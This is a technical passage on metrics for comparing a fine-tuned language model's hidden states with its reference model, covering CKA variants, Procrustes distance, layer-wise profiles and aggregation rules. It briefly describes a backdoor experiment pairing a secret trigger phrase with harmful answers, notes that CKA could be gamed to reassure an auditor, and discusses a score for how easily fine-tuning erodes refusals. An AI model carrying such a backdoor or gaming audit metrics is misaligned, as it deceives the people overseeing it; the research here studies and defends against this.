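A small example shows how far the measures can disagree. Suppose the reference model has two-dimensional hidden states and maps four inputs to the vectors (2, 1), (−2, 1), (−2, −1) and (2, −1), which are the corners of a rectangle. The table shows the effect of five changes to these vectors. The first two columns are averages over the four points. CKA, CCA and the correlation of distances are similarity scores, so 1 means no difference.

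| Change | Cosine distance | Relative L2 | Mean shift | Procrustes distance | CKA | CCA | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 90 degrees | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add (3, 0) to every point | 0.68 | 1.34 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Double every point | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.47 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Triple the second coordinate | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0 | 4 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Make (2, 1) ten times as long | 0 | 2.25 | 5.03 | 17.4 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

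The rotation turns all four points by 90 degrees, moving (2, 1) to (−1, 2), for example. Every hidden state therefore has a cosine distance of 1 from its original, but the rectangle keeps its shape, so CKA is 1 and Procrustes distance is 0. In the last row, no point changes direction, so the cosine distance is 0, but CKA falls by almost half.

Adding (3, 0) moves every hidden state by more than its own length without affecting CKA. Without centring, the Procrustes distance in that row would be 6 instead of 0. Whether to ignore such a shift depends on which models are being compared. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compared raw features with centred and rescaled ones, and found that the centred features were more similar for every pair of models it tested. Removing the offset makes sense for models with separate origins, because each model acquired its own. A fine-tuned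 model starts with the same mean as its reference, so any shift comes from fine-tuning, and after narrow fine-tuning the shift can even be readable. Anyone who reports CKA for such a pair should therefore report the mean shift as well.

### Should a rotation count as a change?

Klabunde and colleagues' general rule is that a measure should ignore exactly the changes that leave two representations equivalent for the purpose at hand. Their example is word embeddings with an axis that runs from "dark" to "bright". Treating rotated versions of these embeddings as equivalent makes no sense, because the axis has a fixed meaning.

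The main argument for counting rotation as a difference in a fine-tuned model is that the later layers already rely on information being in particular directions. Suppose an attention head in a later layer uses only the first coordinate of the four points above. Before the rotation it receives 2, −2, −2 and 2. Afterwards it receives −1, −1, 1 and 1, which have zero correlation with the original values. If training hasn't adjusted that head, it has lost all the information it was using, even though CKA is still 1.

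The original reason for ignoring rotation is also much weaker for a fine-tuned model and its reference. As Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) recount in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kornblith and colleagues showed that CKA could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random seeds, where several earlier measures had failed. Those networks never shared a coordinate system, whereas a fine-tuned model starts with the same one as its reference, and we already know which of their layers correspond.

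Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, show mathematically why individual coordinates can matter. Many networks apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative values with zero, so its output bends where a coordinate crosses zero. Rotating the values before this step puts the bends in different places, and no linear map afterwards can move them back. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks match up to an affine map at two adjacent layers, and the task makes real use of every unit's nonlinearity, then the individual units must match one to one, apart from scaling. Their proofs cover ReLU and its smooth relative softplus, but not every function in current use. The result is a strong reason to count a rotation as a difference for values inside an MLP. It doesn't apply directly to the residual stream, where no function acts on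 each coordinate of the running sum.

The cosine distance between two models' residual streams can be 1 even when their outputs are the same. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream doesn't change the output if the matrices that use it rotate with it. Barez and colleagues warn that some features rotate during fine-tuning, which suggests that something similar may happen on a smaller scale.

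Kissane and colleagues' transfer of sparse autoencoders from pretrained to chat models is some evidence that large rotations of the whole stream are uncommon. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) computed both cosine similarity and CKA at every layer of GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2 models, because a pure rotation would lower the cosine but leave CKA near 1. The two measures showed consistent patterns, but the study compared models fine-tuned on clean data with models fine-tuned on corrupted data, and compared neither with the pretrained model. Huang and colleagues did compare fine-tuned models with the original. Average L2 distance and average CKA put their four question formats in the same order, as one would expect without large rotations, but four models is a very small test.

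When comparing a model with its own reference, it seems better to count rotation as change by default. Undoing a rotation requires coordinated changes to many later matrices, and training has no obvious reason to make them. A researcher can also check whether the later layers have adapted to a rotation. If the squared difference between X and Y is 100, and the best rotation reduces it to 20, then rotation accounts for 80% of the difference. The researcher can then insert the fine-tuned model's hidden states into the reference model, once as they are and once rotated back. If only the rotated-back version produces sensible text, the fine-tuned model's later layers have probably adapted to the new coordinates. The test needs different inputs from those used to fit the rotation, because in thousands of dimensions a rotation can fit a few hundred inputs almost perfectly by chance.

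### Why CKA is too high with few inputs

Even with unlimited data, CKA can stay close to 1 when the hidden states have changed noticeably. Suppose the centred hidden states spread evenly in all directions, and fine-tuning adds unrelated noise whose length is a fraction ε of theirs. CKA is then 1/(1 + ε²), so noise a tenth as long as the hidden states lowers it only to 0.99, and noise half as long lowers it only to 0.8. The average CKA values that Huang and colleagues report, between 0.990 and 0.994, are therefore less reassuring than they look.

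Having few inputs makes this worse. In 4,096 dimensions, 100 random vectors are almost perpendicular to one another and have almost the same length. Their table of dot products has large values on the diagonal, where each vector meets itself, and values near zero everywhere else. Any other set of 100 random vectors gives a similar table, so CKA is close to 1 even though the two sets have nothing in common. Murphy and colleagues quote an approximation for this effect. If both matrices contain independent random values and have the same number of dimensions D, it simplifies to

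$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{D}{D+N+1}.$$

With 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated matrices have a CKA of about 0.98 for 100 inputs, 0.80 for 1,000 and 0.29 for 10,000. For the 1,992 inputs and 2,560 dimensions in Huang and colleagues' study, the formula gives 0.56. Real hidden states usually vary along far fewer directions than they have dimensions, so the CKA of unrelated hidden states is probably lower than the formula gives, but still above zero. This baseline also differs between layers and models, which makes their scores harder to compare.

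Murphy and colleagues showed that ordinary CKA can indicate similarity where there is none. They compared layers of image-recognition networks with brain scans (fMRI) and magnetic recordings (MEG) of people looking at the same pictures. When they shuffled the brain data so that each recording was matched to the wrong picture, ordinary CKA fell slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG. A debiased version of CKA was zero for the shuffled data, as it should be. With the correct order, it showed a small similarity for fMRI and none for MEG.

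*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found the same fault when comparing representations of generated text. Adding noise to the representations, or shuffling them so that they no longer corresponded, raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA.

The debiased version leaves out the comparison of each input with itself. Let K̃ and L̃ be the two tables, calculated from uncentred hidden states, with zeros on the diagonal, and let **1** be a column of ones. The corrected numerator is

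$$S(X,Y) = \frac{1}{N(N-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(N-1)(N-2)} - \frac{2}{N-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right].$$

The first term sums the products of matching entries, and the other two do the centring. Debiased CKA is S(X, Y) divided by the square root of S(X, X) times S(Y, Y). Unlike ordinary CKA, it can be negative.

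Each S is right on average, but a ratio of such estimates generally isn't. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA, or for squared Procrustes distance. They recommend avoiding the division when data are limited:

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = S(X,X) + S(Y,Y) - 2\,S(X,Y).$$

Like CKA, this squared centred kernel distance is unaffected by rotations and shifts, but it does change under a uniform rescaling. For neuroscience, where electrodes reach only some of the neurons, Xiong and colleagues add a correction to the first two terms. A researcher with the weights of both models can record every coordinate, so they don't need the correction. Xiong and colleagues also prove that the error shrinks as the number of inputs and neurons grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the space of possible inputs is.

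Xiong and colleagues claim only that this distance is easier to estimate, not that it is better in general. Without the division, its size depends on the scale of the hidden states, so values from different layers aren't directly comparable. They also warn that resampling the data, the usual way to get error bars, is unreliable when the distance is close to zero. The distance is likely to be that small for a lightly fine-tuned model.

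### When a few inputs decide the score

CKA multiplies dot products together, so inputs with very long vectors heavily influence the result. Suppose there are 1,000 points in the plane, with a variance of 1 in each direction, and fine-tuning moves one point from near the centre to 100 units to the right. The other 999 points don't move, but CKA falls from 1 to about 0.13. Debiasing raises it only to about 0.30. The average cosine distance is at most 0.002, because only one of the 1,000 points moved and its cosine distance can't exceed 2.

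Such a move doesn't necessarily change what the model does. If the next layer's output depends only on whether a point is to the right or left of the centre, a point that was slightly to the right produces the same output after the move. Murphy and colleagues summarise work from 2022 and 2023 in which Davari and colleagues found that, in real networks, CKA is sensitive to moving a subset of the inputs, and that the score can be pushed up or down almost at will without changing the network's behaviour. A developer could therefore, in principle, train a model to have a CKA that reassures an auditor.

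The opposite error, a high score for mostly unrelated representations, is more likely to happen by accident. Suppose both models place one point 100 units to the right, and the other 999 points in one model have no relation to those in the other. Ordinary CKA is then about 0.82. Kissane and colleagues found extremely long vectors in language models at the marker that opens a text, and a fine-tuned model may well inherit them from its reference. Debiasing removes most of the effect of a single shared outlier because it drops that point's comparison with itself. It doesn't help much if the sample includes the opening markers of 100 texts, because their vectors all resemble one another. Leaving out the opening markers is simpler and works better.

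Another option is mutual k-nearest neighbours, which finds the k closest inputs to each input in each model and counts how many are the same. A distant point then affects only the few neighbourhoods that include it, however far away it is. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle* used this score, with k set to 10, as a check on debiased CKA and found that the main trends held. It cautions that the score is noisy on small datasets and depends on k.

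### Different formulas with the same name

Two papers that report "CKA" may have calculated different things. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, examined five software packages and needed 12 names to tell their versions of CKA apart. The versions differ in how they measure the similarity between two inputs (a dot product or a function that emphasises nearby points), in the estimator (ordinary or debiased in one of several ways), and in the final score (a similarity or an angle). A CKA of 0.99 is equivalent to an angle of 0.14 radians, so one package can report 0.99 and another 0.14 for the same pair of models.

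Cloos and colleagues compared versions of CKA on artificial datasets of 40 inputs and 20 dimensions, adding increasing amounts of noise to a copy of each dataset. The scores for the same pair of datasets varied widely between versions, and no simple rescaling converted one version's scores into another's. A paper that reports CKA should therefore name all three choices, or at least the package and function that produced the number.

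### A few very large coordinates

Cosine distance has a weakness of its own. In many transformers, a handful of the residual stream's coordinates are far larger than the rest, and these can hide a change in all the others. Take a hidden state with one coordinate of 100 and a hundred coordinates of 1, and suppose fine-tuning flips the sign of all the small ones. The dot product of the two vectors is 10,000 − 100 = 9,900 and each has a squared length of 10,100, so the cosine distance is

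$$1 - \frac{9{,}900}{10{,}100} \approx 0.02.$$

Without the large coordinate, the two vectors would be exact opposites and the distance would be 2. Relative L2 distance has a milder form of the same problem, since the large coordinate lowers it from 2 to 0.2. A small coordinate can still matter, because a later layer can multiply it by a large weight.

If the large coordinate has nearly the same value for every input, subtracting a mean removes most of it. The researcher should subtract the reference model's mean from both models' hidden states, because subtracting each model's own mean would also erase any shift in the mean that fine-tuning caused. CKA already centres the data, so a constant coordinate doesn't affect it. But if the large coordinate varies a lot between inputs, it dominates CKA too.

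A few large coordinates can dominate the distance. To prevent this, the researcher can divide each coordinate by its standard deviation in the reference model, which gives every coordinate a similar influence. However, this also magnifies coordinates that barely vary and may contain little except noise. The researcher can avoid this problem by instead calculating the distance with and without the few largest coordinates. A big gap between the two results shows that those coordinates dominated the distance.

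## Which layers does fine-tuning change most?

Fine-tuning usually changes the hidden states near a model's output more than those near its input. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested this with 240 training runs on 15 models with 110 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most of the models were transformers, but one was a state-space model (Mamba) and one was a recurrent network (RWKV).

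For each run, Billa put 290 mathematical and relational texts through the model before and after training. Billa averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each text and compared them at seven depths, from 10% of the way through the model to the last layer. The two measures were Procrustes distance and 1 − CKA, both of which are higher when the hidden states have changed more. Billa first scaled the matrices to the same magnitude, which limits the Procrustes distance to between 0 and √2 (about 1.41). At √2, the hidden states are essentially unrelated. Billa then fitted a straight line to the seven values and took its slope. A slope of 0.3 means that the line is 0.3 higher at the output than at the input.

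The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs that used ordinary training methods on the nine main models. The exception, a run on the code model CodeGen, had a slope of −0.03. Twelve further runs on models with 1.3 to 6.9 billion parameters also had positive slopes.

Part of this result follows from how Billa trained the models. In 38 of the 190 runs, Billa froze the bottom half of the layers, which almost guarantees a positive slope. Billa's "standard" condition also lowers the learning rate by 5% with each layer from top to bottom. But the slope was also positive in all 38 runs with no frozen layers and the same learning rate throughout, so these choices can't explain the whole pattern.

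### What the slope leaves out

An earlier layer can change more than the last one even when the slope is positive. Billa trained Pythia-160m with SimCSE, an objective that teaches a model to give two noisy copies of a sentence similar representations. The Procrustes distance was 0.13 at 10% depth, between 0.98 and 1.18 through the middle, and 0.57 at the last layer. The slope was still 0.42 because the first value was so low. In 16 of the 190 runs, 13 of them on Pythia or CodeGen, an earlier layer changed more than the last one.

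The formula also affects how concentrated the change looks. Measured by 1 − CKA, the last of the seven depths accounts for an average of 41% of the total change in BERT-base and 98% in GPT-2 medium. (These figures are from the study's table; Billa's text gives 42% and 99%.) But the rest of GPT-2 can change more than these shares suggest. In the standard run that continued its next-token training, the last layer's share is 99% by 1 − CKA and only 62% by Procrustes distance. One reason is that 1 − CKA grows roughly with the square of a small change, so small changes almost disappear from the total. A few very large coordinates in the earlier layers could also lower those layers' share by hiding changes in their other coordinates, although Billa didn't test this.

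The profile was usually steeper when the new training objective was further from the one used in pretraining. Billa measured this distance before any fine-tuning by comparing the gradients that the two objectives produce at the last layer. The distance and the slope had a positive rank correlation in eight of the nine main models. In BERT-base, for example, the average slope was 0.26 when training continued with the original masked-word prediction and 0.53 when it used SimCSE.

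BERT's slope was steepest, at 1.09, on the task of predicting whether one sentence follows another. The pretrained model answered yes for 88% of the pairs, although only half were consecutive. Billa argues that most examples therefore pushed the model in the same direction, which concentrated the change near the output.

### Larger updates or a property of the model?

Training calculates the error at the output and passes it back through the layers, so later layers may change more just because they receive larger updates. AdamW, the optimizer in these runs, reduces this difference by dividing each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, but doesn't make updates equal across layers.

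Billa tested this explanation with a control called equal-step. After every training step, the control rescales the update to each layer so that

$$\frac{\|\Delta W_\ell\|}{\|W_\ell\|} = 10^{-3}.$$

Each layer's weights therefore move by 0.1% of their own length, in the direction of the AdamW update. If larger updates fully explain the profile across layers, its slope should disappear.

Billa applied the control to five small transformers with two kinds of block. In a sequential block, attention adds its output to the residual stream first, and the MLP then processes the result. BERT, OPT and GPT-2 use this design. Pythia and CodeGen use parallel blocks, in which attention and the MLP process the same incoming vector:

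$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The table gives the slope of the Procrustes distance under standard training, then under equal-step training. Barlow Twins, like SimCSE, trains on two noisy copies of each text.

| Model | Block | Original objective | Masked spans | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
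| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.19 → 0.39 | 0.33 → −0.23 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.85 → −0.01 | 0.65 → 0.38 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.13 → 0.00 | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.42 → −0.11 | 0.28 → −0.24 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.16 | 0.40 → −0.15 | 0.28 → −0.16 |

By Billa's count, which treats Pythia's slope of 0.02 as zero, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases with sequential blocks and 2 of 8 with parallel blocks. Equalizing the updates made several slopes steeper, so update size can't be the whole explanation. But it clearly matters in some models, since the slope for Pythia's original objective disappeared.

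The negative slopes are weaker evidence than the count suggests. With SimCSE, standard training moved OPT's hidden states at 10% depth by only 0.01, while equal-step training moved them by 1.19. Billa explains that such objectives send almost no gradient to the early layers of these models, and equal-step training magnifies that small gradient into updates that are mostly noise. In all six cases with a negative slope, the distance was at least 0.75 at every depth, so the models had lost so much of their original representation throughout that it hardly matters which layer changed most.

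The contrast between the two designs also depends on model size. Billa repeated the control on two larger models, with one run of next-token training each. The slope was 0.10 for OPT-1.3B and 0.27 for Pythia-1.4B, so the order of the two families reversed and the model with parallel blocks had the steeper profile. Billa describes this as a narrowing of the contrast. OPT and Pythia also differ in ways other than their blocks, and Billa notes that a causal claim would require models that differ only in their blocks.

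Even if the slope remains under equal-step, the later layers may not have a special role. The residual stream is a running sum, so the difference at each layer includes the differences added by earlier layers. If every layer added a difference of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the total difference would have length 2 after four layers and 4 after sixteen. Whether the relative distance also rises depends on how fast the hidden states grow. A profile of hidden states therefore can't show how much of the change at layer 20 comes from layer 20's own weights.

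Given the control, the profile most likely depends on the combination of model, training objective and update size. A steep profile in one model may therefore not appear after a different kind of training.

### Instruction tuning in larger models

Billa's runs didn't include instruction tuning. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the published base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose these families because the tuned versions had gone through supervised fine-tuning alone, without reinforcement learning or other preference training.

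The change was again largest near the output. In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The shift of the mean was below 1 for most of the depth but rose above 12 in the last five layers. The mean shift probably exaggerates the difference between the last layers and the earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues also found that hidden states in both versions of a model become much larger over roughly the last fifth of the layers, so the same relative change produces a larger shift there. This growth can't explain the fall in CKA, because rescaling doesn't affect CKA.

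*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in four smaller models fine-tuned for specific tasks. CKA fell most over roughly the last tenth of the layers.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models themselves and measured how far the attention weights moved. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they moved by about 0.05 in early layers and more than 0.10 in the last. Layers whose weights moved further also had lower cosine similarity between the two versions, with a correlation of −0.79. We would expect this correlation if larger updates caused the profile. But without a control like equal-step, weight movement and similarity could both depend on something else that varies with depth.

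### Can susceptible layers be found in advance?

*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) claims that the layers most susceptible to fine-tuning can be identified from the original model alone. For each layer, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues calculate the average CKA between that layer and its neighbours in the same model. A low average means that the representation changes abruptly from one layer to the next at that point.

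They then fine-tune the model, restore a small group of consecutive layers to their original weights, and measure the prediction error on the new task. The more the error rises, the more the fine-tuned model relied on the changes in those layers. Across five instruction-tuned models and five datasets, the rank correlation between neighbour CKA and this error ranged from −0.51 to −0.97. Restoring layers where neighbour CKA was low, indicating an abrupt change between layers, therefore tended to raise the error most.

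The evidence is probably weaker than the correlations suggest, because the groups of layers overlap. Results for adjacent layers, such as 10 and 11, are bound to be similar, so 32 layers provide far fewer than 32 independent comparisons. The method also failed on the only model that had just been through pretraining, the base version of Llama-2-7B, where the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15.

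In the chat version of Llama-2-7B, the abrupt changes came between layers 8 and 14 of 32, with little change after layer 15. Liu and colleagues measured how much the task depended on the new weights, not how far fine-tuning moved the hidden states. A layer can score high on one measure and low on the other, so their result need not contradict the rising profile.

They also tested whether the susceptible layers are useful for defence. They fine-tuned the chat model on 107 harmful instructions, pairing half with a secret trigger phrase and a harmful answer, and the rest with a safe answer. With no layers frozen, GPT-4 gave the most harmful rating to 35% of the fine-tuned model's answers on a safety benchmark. Freezing the five layers with the highest neighbour CKA reduced this to 17.7%, and freezing the five with the lowest reduced it to 9%.

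### Do the layers that change most matter most?

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes* compares the size of the change at each layer with the layer's importance for the task. The study covers GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, with two datasets each for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. Besides CKA, it measures the KL divergence between the two models' attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. It also uses the logit lens to check how well each layer's hidden states predict the correct answer.

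To estimate importance, the study uses edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection between one component, such as an attention head or an MLP, and a later component that uses its output. The method runs the fine-tuned model on a normal text x and on a corrupted version x′, in which a mask replaces the information needed for the task. For sentiment classification, for example, it masks words such as "tedious". It then estimates how much the score for the correct answer would change if a single edge carried the corrupted signal:

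$$S = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla_a \mathcal{L}(x)\cdot\big(a(x)-a(x')\big)\big]\right|.$$

Here a is the activation at the receiving component, and 𝓛 measures how far the correct answer's logit exceeds the highest logit among the wrong answers. The gradient estimates the effect of every edge without a separate run for each. The researchers kept the 400 highest-scoring edges and added up their scores within each layer.

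The important edges were concentrated in a few layers, while attention changes were spread more evenly. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones with the highest importance. The study calls the relationship weak, but it relies on charts and gives no correlation coefficient across layers. It also doesn't directly compare importance with the CKA profile, so the evidence that hidden-state change and importance are unrelated is weaker than the title suggests.

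The attribution method can also miss important edges. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while the corruption can be large. Suppose the score rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the normal activation is 3 and the corrupted one is 0, the corruption lowers the score by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the method gives the edge no importance. The formula also averages before taking the absolute value, so an edge that raises the score by 2 on half the texts and lowers it by 2 on the other half gets no importance either.

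Replacing the signals on the chosen edges reduced performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. This confirms that the chosen edges matter as a group, but not that the method divides importance correctly between layers. The largest model in the study has only 7 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involves long reasoning or open conversation.

A more basic reason why change and importance might not match is that the method finds the parts the fine-tuned model uses for the task, which fine-tuning may not have changed. For example, an attention head that copies names from a passage could be essential for answering questions both before and after training, without changing at all. Restoring a layer's old weights, as Liu and colleagues did, is a better test of whether the change itself matters.

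Zhao and colleagues tried the reverse, inserting layers from the tuned version of OLMo 2 13B into the base version. Inserting the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points, and inserting the last fifth lowered it by 0.2. Inserting layers from the middle raised it by 0.3 points. These effects are too small to rank the layers.

Their other experiment showed larger differences. They trained LoRA matrices in only part of the model, keeping the total number of trainable weights nearly constant. On a set of school maths problems, training only an interior fifth of OLMo 2 7B's layers gave 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% for training all layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the last fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. So training only the layers that ordinary fine-tuning changes most can give lower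 accuracy than training every layer.

Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025), in *SliceFine*, go further and argue that the exact location hardly matters. They report that training a few narrow, randomly chosen slices of the weight matrices, spread across the layers, can match full fine-tuning. Their proof assumes that every slice already overlaps with the directions the task needs, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof. These results don't contradict those of Zhao and colleagues, because Zhao and colleagues confined training to one part of the model. If a model can learn the same task through many different sets of weights, a large change at one layer doesn't show that the task required a change there.

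## How can measurements from many layers be combined?

An aggregation rule turns a depth profile into one number, and the choice of rule can decide which of two models appears to have changed more. Suppose two fine-tuned models, A and B, have four layers each and the following distances from their reference:

$$A = (0.02,\ 0.03,\ 0.05,\ 0.40), \qquad B = (0.10,\ 0.12,\ 0.13,\ 0.15).$$

Model A has changed a lot in its last layer and hardly at all in earlier layers, while Model B has changed by about the same amount in every layer. The mean change across layers is 0.125 for both models.

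### Simple rules

The table applies seven common rules to both profiles, where d₁ to d_L are the distances at the L layers.

| Rule | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_\ell d_\ell$ | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Root mean square | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_\ell d_\ell^2}$ | 0.202 | 0.126 |
| Maximum | $\max_\ell d_\ell$ | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Last layer | $d_L$ | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Late band (here K = 2) | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\ell=L-K+1}^{L} d_\ell$ | 0.225 | 0.14 |
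| Depth weights | $\sum_\ell \ell\, d_\ell \,/\, \sum_\ell \ell$ | 0.183 | 0.133 |
| Trimmed mean (here m = 1) | $\frac{1}{L-2m}\sum_{\ell=m+1}^{L-m} d_\ell$ | 0.04 | 0.125 |

The mean is easy to explain, and a single noisy layer barely affects it in a deep model. In a model with 32 layers, raising one layer's distance by 0.32 raises the mean by only 0.01. For the same reason, the mean is a poor way to detect a change confined to one layer.

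The maximum is very sensitive to such a change, but also to noise, and more layers give more chances for a high value. If the distances were independent draws from one normal distribution, the highest of 4 would be about 1.0 standard deviation above the average, and the highest of 32 about 2.1. Correlation between neighbouring layers weakens this effect, but deeper models still tend to have higher maxima. The root mean square is a compromise between the mean and the maximum.

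The last layer is closest to the output, but the distance measured there may not reflect an earlier change that later layers cancelled. Combining distances from a band of late layers makes the result depend less on any single layer. The band's width should probably be a fixed fraction of the model's depth, because eight layers are 22% of a 36-layer model but only 10% of an 80-layer one.

Depth weights gradually increase from earlier to later layers. Fine-tuning usually changes later layers most, so they already contribute most to a plain mean, and the weights increase their share. In profile A, the last layer accounts for 80% of the plain mean and 87% of the depth-weighted one.

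A trimmed mean leaves out either some layers at each end of the network or the layers with the highest and lowest values. Both versions give the same result for A and B because both profiles rise with depth. A's trimmed mean is about a third of B's, because trimming removes the only layer where A has changed much.

In *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Ding (2026) use the inner 80% of layers to test similarity scores between the hidden states of images and text within one model. If a researcher used the same rule to compare a fine-tuned model with its reference, it would leave out the last tenth of the layers, which fine-tuning often changes most. Trimming makes sense if the researcher has reason to distrust the first and last layers, but it can remove most of the effect of fine-tuning from the measurement.

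Changing the aggregation rule also can't fix a distance that misses the change at every layer. Wang and colleagues replaced image tokens with random noise of the same length, which lowered accuracy on questions about images by 38 to 50 percentage points in all 13 models they tested. Four similarity scores, including CKA, still couldn't consistently distinguish the noise from real images. They attribute this to the MLP weights, which push image and text tokens towards the same few directions whatever the image contains. A fine-tuned model and its reference have nearly identical weights, which could likewise partly explain a high similarity between them.

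For the maximum, the order of the calculation matters too. Suppose one text has distances of 0.4 and 0 at two layers, and another has 0 and 0.4. Averaging over texts first gives a profile of (0.2, 0.2), with a maximum of 0.2. Taking the maximum for each text first and then averaging gives 0.4. The second method is better at detecting changes that affect different texts at different depths. (The plain mean is the same in either order.)

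### Several summaries of the same models

Huang and colleagues define four summaries for their models fine-tuned on cancer guidelines. Three use relative L2 distance: the mean over all 36 layers, the mean over a band of eight deep layers, and the value at the last layer. The fourth is the standard deviation of CKA across layers, which measures how uneven the profile is. The standard deviation distinguishes the profiles of A and B, which the mean can't, because it is 0.159 for A and 0.018 for B.

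These summaries were made to find out which question format teaches a model new guidelines with the least change to its hidden states. This directly compares fine-tuned models with their reference, so the rules apply here unchanged.

| Question format | Mean L2, all layers | L2, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Matching cases to a shared list of answers | 0.039 | 0.097 |
| Fill in the blank | 0.047 | 0.114 |
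| Multiple select | 0.049 | 0.111 |
| Short answer | 0.055 | 0.127 |

The matching format changed the model least and the short-answer format changed it most, whether measured by the mean or by the last layer. Multiple-select questions changed the model more than fill-in-the-blank questions by the mean, but less by the last layer. The gap between these two formats is at most 0.003 by either measure, and Huang and colleagues analyse one model per format, so another random seed could easily reverse either order.

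The size of the advantage also depends on the rule. Matching questions produced 29% less change than short-answer training by the mean, 24% less at the last layer, and 31% less in the deep band (0.058 compared with 0.084). A researcher who calculates several summaries should choose the main one before seeing the results, or report them all.

Even the definition of a late band can be inconsistent. The appendix describes the band as layers 29 to 36, but also as the eight deepest layers "excluding the final layer". Both descriptions can't be true of a 36-layer model. The main text refers to layers 28 to 35, which would match layers 29 to 36 if its numbering starts at zero.

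### Repeated counting and model depth

Adding up distances across layers can count the same change many times, because the residual stream carries the change forward from the layer where it enters. Suppose fine-tuning makes layer 3 of a 32-layer model add an extra vector of length 1, and no later layer responds to it. The distance is then 1 at each of layers 3 to 32, for a total of 30. If layer 30 adds the same vector instead, the total is only 3.

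More generally, let u_k be the extra vector that layer k adds, and let δ_ℓ be the total difference between the two models' hidden states after layer ℓ. Then

$$\delta_\ell = \sum_{k\le \ell} u_k, \qquad \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \delta_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{L} (L-k+1)\,u_k.$$

Adding up the differences therefore counts a vector added at layer 3 ten times as heavily as one added at layer 30. Dividing by the number of layers doesn't help, because it scales both totals equally. Weighting layer ℓ by ℓ/L helps somewhat, but the totals are then 16.4 and 2.9, so the early change still counts 5.6 times as heavily.

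In real models, later layers respond to an extra vector and may amplify or cancel it. A mean over layers therefore depends on which layer a change enters at, how many layers it lasts and how later layers respond to it.

Measuring the difference each layer adds, instead of the running total, avoids the repeated counting. The researcher calculates u_ℓ = δ_ℓ − δ_{ℓ−1}, then takes its length. The subtraction comes first because two successive differences of length 5 could be the same vector, in which case the layer added nothing, or opposite vectors, in which case it added a difference of length 10. But u_ℓ also includes the layer's response to its changed input, even if the layer's own weights did not change. TuCo, a measure of fine-tuning's share of the summed layer outputs, separates this response from the effect of changed weights.

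A sum without normalisation also grows with the number of layers. If every layer has a distance of 0.1, the sum is 3.2 for a 32-layer model and 6.4 for a 64-layer one, while the mean is 0.1 for both.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, use such a sum in their Geometric Fragility Score. They designed it to indicate, before any further training, how easily fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests:

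$$\mathrm{GFS} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\; g_\ell\,\big(1 - |\cos(v_\ell, r_\ell)|\big).$$

At each layer, v is a direction along which the hidden states of the aligned model vary much more than those of its base model. The gap g is the distance along v between the average harmful and average benign prompts, in standard deviations. The last factor lowers the score if v is close to r, a reference direction for refusal that runs from the average benign prompt to the average harmful one.

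The weights add up to (L + 1)/2, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the score therefore reflects the model's depth. The total is 14.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and 21.5 for Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. If the two models had the same gap and the same angle at every layer, Gemma's score would be 48% higher. Dividing by the total weight would remove this effect.

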